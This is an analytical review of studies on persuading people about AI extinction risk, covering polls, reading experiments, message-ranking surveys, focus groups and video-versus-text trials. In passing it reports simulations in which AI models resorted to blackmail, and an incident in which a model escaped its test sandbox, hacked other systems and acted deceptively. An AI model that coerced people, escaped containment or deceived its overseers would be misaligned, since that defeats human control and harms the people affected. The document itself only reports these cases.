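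However, this compares separate polls, and Grace and Young did not assign people to them at random. Forty people is also a small group, and the two polls may have differed in how people entered their answers. An experiment that randomly added or removed the counterarguments would be cheap to run and much more convincing.

If the effect is real, the order of the text might explain some of it, because the counterarguments came last and were left unanswered. A commenter on the post suggested following each one with a response, which might reverse the effect again or just cancel it, leaving the effect of the original argument. A talk with discussion, such as the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, has time for such responses.

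The result is bad news for anyone who relies on short, one-sided texts. Someone who reads a paragraph about AI risk today may well read a critic's objection next week, and the objection will then be the more recent argument. The 1.3-point rise was measured within minutes, before any critic had replied, so it is probably close to the most that such a paragraph achieves.

### Which arguments did best

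The eleven texts fall into three groups by their effect on people's estimates:

| Effect on estimates | Text | Central claim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | AI may let some people impose a future that most others would find catastrophic |
| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up and spread other dangerous technologies |
| Highest | Loss of control via speed | Events may move too fast for humans to make real choices |
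| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate animals through superior abilities, and AI's abilities will exceed ours |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Powerful AIs will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Lowest | Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended harm |
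| Lowest | Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks |
| Lowest | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify kinds of competition that can harm everyone |
| Lowest | Music production (control) | AI may contribute a lot to making music |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts think there is a substantial chance of catastrophe |

Grace noticed that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of arguments about dangerous new agents. This fits the idea that one-paragraph arguments persuade readers who already accept the premises, since everyone has seen people abuse power.

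But only about 45 people read each text. Even if all eleven were equally effective, the best and worst texts would typically differ by almost 30 points in the share of people raising their estimate minus the share lowering it, so the exact order means very little. There is slightly better evidence that the bottom group is weaker than the rest, because it contains the control and the three arguments that Grace and Young thought were worst. Chance alone would put four particular texts in the bottom five about 1.5% of the time. However, Grace listed the three arguments after seeing the results, and it was easy to predict that the music text would do badly.

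The text on expert opinion performed worst, which surprised Grace because advocates use that argument constantly. A reader who commented on the post offered a plausible explanation. The text gave 5% as an example of the "substantial" probability that experts assign to extinction, but participants' initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. At least half of them therefore already put the risk at more than twice the experts' figure, and should have lowered their estimates if they trusted the experts.

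The result therefore doesn't show that the public ignores experts, and may show that people listen to them. Advocates who quote a 5% risk expect the figure to shock people, but it will seem high only to listeners who had a lower number in mind. Telling people that experts are worried, without giving a figure, could have a different effect.

The results for the control text, which was about AI making music, are a problem for ranking messages by how persuasive people say they are. Of the eleven texts, it was the third worst at raising estimates but the third most "compelling". The differences in ratings were small, with every text averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5. People can also reasonably call a text compelling because they believe it, and it is easy to believe that AI will make a lot of music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Grace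 considered the music result "a bit of a blow" to the hope that the public can recognise an argument as better than random noise.

### Seven pages instead of a paragraph

The best evidence that a short reading can change people's views of AI comes from an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects those views. The researchers wrote four neutral reading packets about chatbots or recommendation systems, two with human terms and two without. In case the wording had no effect, they added a fifth packet, "Doomsday", to check whether one sitting could change anyone's opinion at all.

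The Doomsday packet had seven or eight pages of excerpts from three texts: an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Participants were Americans on Prolific without a background in computer science, and the study took them 38 minutes on average. Hou and colleagues tested them on the reading and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. That left 815 people, of whom 97 had read the Doomsday packet.

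Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday readers as a pre-post study, without comparing them to the other groups. But they assigned the packets at random and published the averages for every group, so readers of the four neutral packets can serve as a comparison group. Each scale has five points:

| Opinion | Change, Doomsday packet | Average change, neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
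| Safety testing can prevent harm from AI | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.5 |
| AI has a positive effect on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.5 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.4 |

The comparison matters most for loss of control, because the survey used different statements on this topic before and after the reading. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The later ones were stronger, such as that humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among the Doomsday readers, where it fell by 0.14. Hou and colleagues tested only that fall and found it inconclusive, but the comparison with the other groups suggests that the packet did make people more worried about losing control.

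That estimate is rough. Agreement fell by only about 0.35 among people who read the neutral packets on chatbots, and the difference from that group is 0.2. Those packets included an article about how little researchers understand the models. The other two results are firmer, because the question about society was identical both times and the difference for safety testing has a margin of error of about 0.2. The exclusions slightly weaken the comparison, because they removed 3 of 100 Doomsday readers but 38 of 200 readers of one neutral packet.

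Hou and colleagues treat half a point, which is one eighth of the scale's range, as a small but meaningful effect. It is equivalent to half the readers moving one step, for instance from "neutral" to "slightly negative". The packet had little or no effect on opinions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, or about whether AI will replace human workers. So it seems to have changed people's minds about the subjects it covered without making them more negative about AI in general.

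By contrast, using human terms made no detectable difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the neutral packets on both technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This result agrees with O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that message design choices usually matter little. Advocates with limited time to improve an article should probably spend it on the argument rather than on whether a model "decides" or "outputs".

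The experiment had no question about the probability of extinction or support for any policy, and no follow-up survey.

### Readings for AI experts

Experts are harder to persuade, but they matter because journalists and legislators ask them whether to take the risk seriously. In the earliest test of readings for experts, a pilot reported in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 machine-learning researchers. The researchers rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative.

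The favourite among the researchers in Gates and Burns's study was *More is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might seek power came last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for material by people in their own field, and they disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that readings popular with people already worried about AI may not suit this audience.

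The top two pieces had average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4, which are too close to show that one was better liked. The gap between the top and bottom pieces is more informative, but a commenter pointed out that some of the better-liked pieces put less emphasis on existential risk. Readers can like an introduction because it makes weaker claims. The same researchers also went through all eight pieces, over three hours of material, in a set order, so their reaction to each one probably depended on what they had already read.

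Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured changes in belief instead. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after a reading of under five minutes. Field randomly assigned each of them one of four excerpts:

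- *Of Myths and Moonshine*, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, which summarises the worry about AI systems with the wrong goals
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a warning that concentrates on other technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article on preventing misuse of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline

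Agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated fell slightly, and agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about them rose slightly. Neither change was statistically significant, and the excerpts had similar effects. Russell's was the one that experts found most convincing. (It had come only fifth of eight in the pilot, against stronger competition.)

Field interprets the lack of change in opinion as support for the idea that experts hold robust worldviews, and suggests that they may be defensive. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per excerpt. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin of error on the difference between two excerpts is almost half a point. The Doomsday packet, a much longer reading, had an effect of about half a point. Field's experiment could easily have missed a worthwhile effect, so it is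 weak evidence that experts resist persuasion. Agreement with one of the main statements also had little room to rise, because 77% agreed from the start that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also found that many of the experts did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some skepticism results from unfamiliarity, in which case good explainers should reduce it. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it would also appear if people who already worry about AI read more about it. The reading experiment tests Field's explanation more directly,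 though a single short excerpt can teach people only a little.

Several readers objected to the extrapolation, and one compared the method to expecting transistors to shrink forever. Another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." These objections are similar to the complaints that Gates and Burns collected, and they suggest that a vivid scenario may do more harm than good with this audience.

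### Asking people whether they changed

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which 100 members of the American public were each given one of four readings on AI risk. They spent about three minutes on average on the reading and the questions. Of these participants, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Only 19% reported no change in their concern, whereas 65% of the people in the AI Impacts poll gave the same estimate twice.

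The contrast may be partly because concern and probability are different outcomes, but most of it probably comes from how Wilson asked about concern. Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before the reading, and had no comparison group that read something else. Instead, Wilson asked participants whether the reading had affected their concern. They could answer "less concerned", "no change", or "slightly", "moderately" or "much more concerned", which gave them three ways to report a rise and one to report a fall. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and family.

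Questions of this kind are unreliable even when the options are balanced and the respondents are strangers. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2020) gives the example of a 2017 poll about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama whom several women had accused of sexual misconduct toward them when they were underage. In it, 29% of voters said the allegations made them more likely to support Moore. Most of them must have been using the question to say that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution: people report their opinion when asked how it changed.

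To test the explanation, Graham and Coppock let a random half of respondents state their opinion before asking whether some information had changed it. This reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. One question used a list of the contents of a 2017 tax law. The corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* show that 70% of Republicans said the list made them more supportive of the law, but only 30% did when they could first say whether they supported it. When Graham and Coppock randomly assigned people to see the list or not, it had no clear effect on support for the law in either party. In 12 of 20 such comparisons, the self-reported change was in the opposite direction to the experimental result.

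In Wilson's pilot, a person who was already fairly worried about AI might well have chosen "moderately more concerned" to express that worry. The bias could be smaller for AI than for tax law, because Graham and Coppock found it mostly among people who identified with a party, and AI risk has been less partisan. But it also appears in questions about worry. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* describes a test in which 39% of people said that a new COVID-19 variant had made them more concerned about the pandemic. Another random group rated their current concern and then what they imagined it would have been without the variant, and only 17% rated their current concern higher. If the same ratio held for Wilson's readings, the 79% would fall to about 34%.

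Wilson also cites an effect size, a Cohen's f of 0.228, to show that the readings moderately increased concern. That statistic measures how much the results differed among the four readings. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount, so it doesn't measure how much they raised concern overall.

Comparing the readings avoids some of these problems, because the question was the same for everyone. Wilson scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned":

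| Reading | Average time | Average concern score |
|---|---|---|
| Story about gradually losing control of AI | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 |
| Experts' warnings | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 |
| Analogy of a child hiring someone to run a company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 |
| How AI can take its goals too literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 |

With 25 people per reading, differences this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The story may really be the best, and it had one advantage over the paragraphs in the AI Impacts poll. Readers saw the counterarguments together with replies, in a debate between one character who wants to release a powerful AI system and another who answers each objection to slowing down.

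Expert warnings ranked second here but last in the AI Impacts poll. The reading included a survey in which most AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, but it presented this figure alongside an open letter, famous names and the claim that people who know more about AI worry more. Participants also didn't have to give their own probability, so they had no number to revise downwards.

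A larger trial is under way or recently finished, but it concerns jobs instead of extinction. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan in June to show 1,500 people one of three short educational videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control explains the Coase theorem, an unrelated idea from economics. The outcomes include support for regulating AI and a measure of behavior, whether people sign up to learn new skills. A random half of participants also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions, which will help show how much of an effect comes from merely bringing AI to mind. Data collection was planned for 16 to 27 June 2026, but the registry entry, last updated on 18 June, contains no results.

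## Extinction, jobs or children: tests of which message people choose

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They compared the messages using MaxDiff. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

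Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last. The paper concludes that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". If this is right, many advocates open with their least effective message.

### How MaxDiff works

The 18 messages were split evenly across six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message about 3.3 times (15 × 4 ÷ 18).

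Suppose a question shows four messages, one each about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and weapons both rank above extinction. Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. In a survey of this size, each message appears about 3,500 times. If people picked an extinction message as most compelling 700 times and as least compelling 1,050 times (invented figures), it would score

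(700 − 1,050) ÷ 3,500 = −0.10

MaxDiff avoids a problem with ordinary ratings, where people tend to give everything four out of five. But its scores are entirely relative, so a message that comes last may still have an effect. Because respondents must call something the least compelling in every question, some of the 18 messages would score above zero and others below it whether all were excellent or all were useless.

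### What people chose

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling.

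The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which is a slight exaggeration. It ranked last or second to last of the six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

With 3,500 appearances per message, chance matters much less here than in the tests with 25 or 50 people per reading. This test's weak point is that it used only three messages per theme. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, while the other two averaged about zero. A single badly worded message about extinction could have done the same. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

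### Why extinction might have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, but admit that applying them to AI is "inferential" because nobody has tested them directly on this subject. Some of the paper's results also count against the explanations.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. It draws on terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. On this account, a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets people's attention, but most then dismiss it to protect themselves.

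But weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them did better than messages about inequality and mental health. The children theme is also persuasive partly because it involves death. Focus group participants kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and news about such suicides finally led people to search for "AI regulation". People who avoided thoughts of death would presumably have avoided these stories too.

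In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues reported that 17 laboratories, with about 1,550 participants, could not reproduce the result of a classic terror management experiment, with or without advice from the original researchers. In the original, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. One failed replication doesn't refute the theory, but the theory is a poor basis for advice to campaigners.

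The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself feel unrealistic. This bias is well documented, but a one-sentence message about extinction needn't mention growth, and most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. The bias may matter more for long scenarios. However, the experts in Field's study who objected to *Situational Awareness* thought it extrapolated growth too far, and they presumably understand exponential growth well enough that this bias doesn't explain their objection.

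The third explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. This fits the results best, since most people have a job or a child, or know someone who does. However, the research behind it mainly shows that people remember information better when they connect it to themselves. The respondents most engaged by messages about jobs and children were also 65 or older, an age at which most Americans have retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second. So people don't seem to need a personal stake, though it may help if they can picture the person who would be harmed.

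Making a risk personal can also draw attention away from policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes experiments in which AI helped people imagine how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. Some participants focused on their personal predicament and lost sight of the policy, which in one study was science funding. Similarly, participants in Trippenbach's focus groups cared a great deal about losing their jobs, but they rarely connected this to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

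A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI will cause human extinction. Someone who finds a claim far-fetched will rate it the least compelling of four messages, however they feel about death. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's statement did, might provoke a backlash because people find the comparison implausible or care more about the other threats, though its data don't clearly show that this happens. If disbelief is the main obstacle, advocates need better evidence and examples, and talking about jobs instead wouldn't address that disbelief.

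### Do people know what persuades them?

A campaign that follows a MaxDiff ranking assumes that the messages people prefer are also the ones that change the most minds.

O'Keefe checked a similar assumption in a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, for which researchers had both asked people how persuasive the messages were and measured their effects. The message with the higher rating was more effective in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those studies mostly used ordinary ratings. MaxDiff may do better because it makes people choose, but it still measures people's preferences rather than the messages' effects.

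Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don't ask*, worked with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial of Facebook advertisements for local events, which reached over 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some advertisements politely invited people to take part, while others urgently told them to. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said they preferred the polite version, but the urgent one got more engagement. Engaging with an advertisement is easier than attending an event, so higher engagement may not mean higher attendance.

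Given these results, Trippenbach's ranking should change an advocate's opinion only a little, especially about themes with similar scores. The results don't show that extinction would win a proper experiment.

A randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, comes closer to what advocates need. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding proposal, set out a plan to give different groups messages about different harms and record whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, gives results from the British trial of March 2026. In it, 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI, and the lab scored how willing they were to act:

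| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100 suggests the lab scaled the index to the most effective message. In that case, a score of 14 wouldn't mean 14% of people were willing to act. The essay reports that over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but not how many did so after reading about each harm. If the lab kept the eight groups it had planned, each had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference in signing rates between two groups would be about 6 percentage points.

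Extinction came last again in the British study, which used a better method. This is the best support for Trippenbach's conclusion. The rest of the ranking changed. Environmental damage, which Trippenbach's survey didn't cover, came first. Jobs did only moderately well, which fits the focus groups' reluctance to see unemployment as a political problem. An advocate relying on the American survey would have chosen jobs and missed environmental damage, the harm that made British readers most willing to act.

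### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

If people reject extinction messages because they find them implausible, making the risk more plausible should help. Two rounds of focus groups in summer 2026 provide some evidence that it does.

In a dial test, participants show their reaction to a message by turning a dial up or down as they listen. The researchers plot the average reaction against the script, find the sentences where it rises or falls, and ask the group why. This can reveal that people react badly to one name or statistic in a speech they otherwise like, which a single rating at the end would not show.

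Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on two days in July and two in August. The script began with familiar problems and moved on to catastrophe. In July, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

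For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from the isolated environment where it was being tested, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them. Engagious recommends a script with four stages:

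1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and then AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific government measures, such as testing by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

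Trippenbach and Engagious both advise starting with everyday harms, but Engagious goes on to extinction within the same few minutes and uses a real event to make the step believable. Participants became more receptive to the third stage when they had a reason to believe it, whereas the death-avoidance explanation would predict resistance however well the speaker prepared them.

Wording mattered too. Participants responded much better to the claim that AI is dehumanising than to the claim that it makes people dumber, which they rejected because those who used AI didn't think it had made them dumber. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". Liberals also liked the measures, but some doubted that companies would comply or that the government would enforce them competently.

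Focus groups are good at producing such details but can't easily show what caused a change. The August script differed from the July one in at least three ways. It added the Hugging Face story, used the claim about dehumanisation and acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction. Any of these might have improved the reaction. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any scores. Focus groups are usually small, and one confident participant can sway the others. These groups consisted of conservatives and liberals, so moderates and people with little interest in politics may react differently.

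The tests also don't show that this order is the best one. To find out, Engagious would have had to randomly assign some people to hear the same material in a different order, perhaps with the Hugging Face story first. The opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food and the economy, did badly in the tests, but a well-funded industry campaign would presumably write a better one.

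In the July round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaign that only wants support for such measures may therefore not need to persuade anyone about extinction.

### Whether extinction stories distract people

Critics also object that leading with extinction may draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second.

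Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be.

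The existential headlines had these effects, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
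| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at the usual 5% level would be expected to confirm three or four by chance.

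Only one result suggests distraction, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study. The third study didn't reproduce it. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so there may be a small distraction effect or none. The other results suggest that reading about extinction leaves people as worried about immediate harms as before, or slightly more so.

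The experiments are also evidence about persuasion. Reading five headlines raised people's belief in the risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, roughly half the effect that Hou and colleagues' seven-page "Doomsday" packet had on answers to other questions about AI. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the increase may have come from merely bringing AI to mind. But if existential messages usually made people defensive, belief in the risk should not have risen.

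Participants rated existential harms as considerably less likely than immediate ones, but gave the two about the same impact if they did occur. This fits the explanation that people mostly doubt extinction will happen. (It is also a strange answer, given that one of the two outcomes is the end of humanity. Perhaps many participants gave any serious harm a high score without comparing them.)

In the university's press release, published by SciTechDaily as *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The evidence supports this for individual readers. But parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money, so attending to two risks at once is much harder for them than for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments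 leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

Another version of the distraction argument holds that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which brings AI companies hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and may also have caused the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, someone would still have to show that the money reduced efforts to deal with current harms, which a survey of newspaper readers can't do.

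### Which harm to lead with

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with everyday harms because people already care about their children and their work, while AI is a low priority for them. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's. Unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk also grew in 2026.

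Trippenbach and colleagues call the next step "spillover". Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help with catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single cause called "the environment".

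*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds a British precedent. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed was much broader than the problem that started it, and ministers have since extended it. The essay also notes that more than 800 American community groups oppose data centres, and that local opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. A reader replied that they would join a movement about AI's visible harms but not one focused on extinction, because they think the arguments for extinction are wrong. A message about everyday harms can recruit such people even though an extinction message probably can't.

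Some of the essay's comparisons are weaker. It compares the roughly 300 people at PauseAI's London march in February 2026 with the 1,800 who signed a petition opposing a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, but signing a petition takes much less time than marching. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, also helped to organise the march and supplied half the marchers. The turnout is therefore weak evidence of which message draws more people, though it does show that the two camps can campaign together.

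The main objection to the everyday strategy is that people support a campaign because of a particular concern, and may stop once that concern is addressed. A town that opposes a data centre because of its water bill has won if the company builds elsewhere. Parents may be satisfied with age checks and parental controls, neither of which would stop a company from training a dangerous system. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such campaigns could stall at "shallow or symbolic interventions", and say that spillover depends on campaigners deliberately linking each harm to broader reforms.

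Some campaigns have also stalled. A 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence by a member of Social Change Lab describes how activists campaigned for city bans on facial recognition after the technology misidentified Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, and led to his wrongful arrest. According to the article, such victories have been local and separate, and haven't grown into a movement about the larger risks of AI.

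How serious this is depends on the policy. Compulsory testing and incident reports would help against many kinds of harm, and the July dial tests suggest that people will support them without believing in catastrophe. Harm to teenagers from chatbots is a weaker reason to ban building superintelligence, since a company could make its chatbots safe for teenagers and keep building it. Advocates who want a ban will have to explain the extinction risk at some point. Over half of American voters already oppose companies building superintelligent AI, but they may abandon that position under pressure if they have never heard the main argument for it.

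Advocates and critics also disagree about whether it is acceptable to frighten people. A 2023 editorial in Nature said "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A warning about a 5% chance of extinction may alarm people, but it is irresponsible only if the estimate is unreasonable. The editorial assumes that existential risks aren't actual risks, which is the point in dispute.

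The best evidence on whether fear works comes from climate change. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven approaches with 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text did more than any other approach to make people willing to share information on social media, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that paid for planting trees. If AI is similar, a campaign that judges its frightening videos by how often people share them will overestimate how well they work.

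## Video compared with text

The Existential Risk Observatory's result favoured video, but its clips and articles differed in content as well as format, so format may not explain the difference. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans that kept the content the same.

### The same message, filmed and written

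For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a short clip, read a transcript of it, or get no new information. The transcripts contained every word of the audio and described the important visuals. Each participant went through several messages on different topics, so the two experiments produced 26,584 sets of answers. A participant might watch the first message, read the second and get nothing for the third.

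The first experiment, in March and April 2021, had 4,266 participants, who each got four messages drawn from 48 professionally made political advertisements on subjects such as climate change, healthcare and the minimum wage. The second, in May 2021, had 3,343 participants, who each got three messages drawn from 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. The clips ranged from a news clip of Donald Trump discussing testing rates to a handwashing demonstration.

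One clip showed Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. People who had watched the clip or read the transcript rated how strongly they believed that Sanders had said this. Everyone, including the control group, reported whether they agreed that public college should be free. David Rand, one of the researchers, illustrates the difference between these questions in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* with an advertisement for stain remover. A viewer can believe that the stain really came out of the shirt and still not want to buy the product.

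The table gives the advantage of video over text in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

| Outcome | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened or the statement was made | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Importance of the topic | 0.04 | not asked |
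| Interest in learning more | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Video was clearly better than text at convincing people that something had happened. The average viewer was more convinced than about 60% of readers. Video's advantage on agreement was smaller, with the average viewer scoring higher than about 53% of readers. Assuming a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, which is typical of five-point scales, this advantage was 0.10 to 0.14 points. That is equivalent to about one viewer in eight moving one step further towards agreement than they would have after reading.

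Across all 72 messages, video's largest advantage over text for agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage for belief. The messages probably differ somewhat more than this suggests, because the statistical model pulls the estimate for each one towards the average. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference.

### A small advantage over a small effect

Video's advantage of 0.08 standard deviations can fairly be called "minimal", but text also had little effect. Compared with no information, reading a transcript increased agreement by 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. Adding video's advantage brings the total effects of watching to 0.15 and 0.25. Video was therefore roughly twice as persuasive as text, which matters more to an advocate choosing between them than the size of the gap.

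There are two reasons to think the true ratio is lower. First, a transcript with descriptions of the visuals is dull to read, and Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a proper article might do better. Second, the experiments included only people who were able and willing to watch videos. Everyone first had to pass technical checks, which included watching a test clip with sound and answering questions about it. Of those who had agreed to take part, only 58% passed in the first experiment and 65% in the second. People who were taking the survey on a quiet train, or who dislike videos, probably dropped out at this point.

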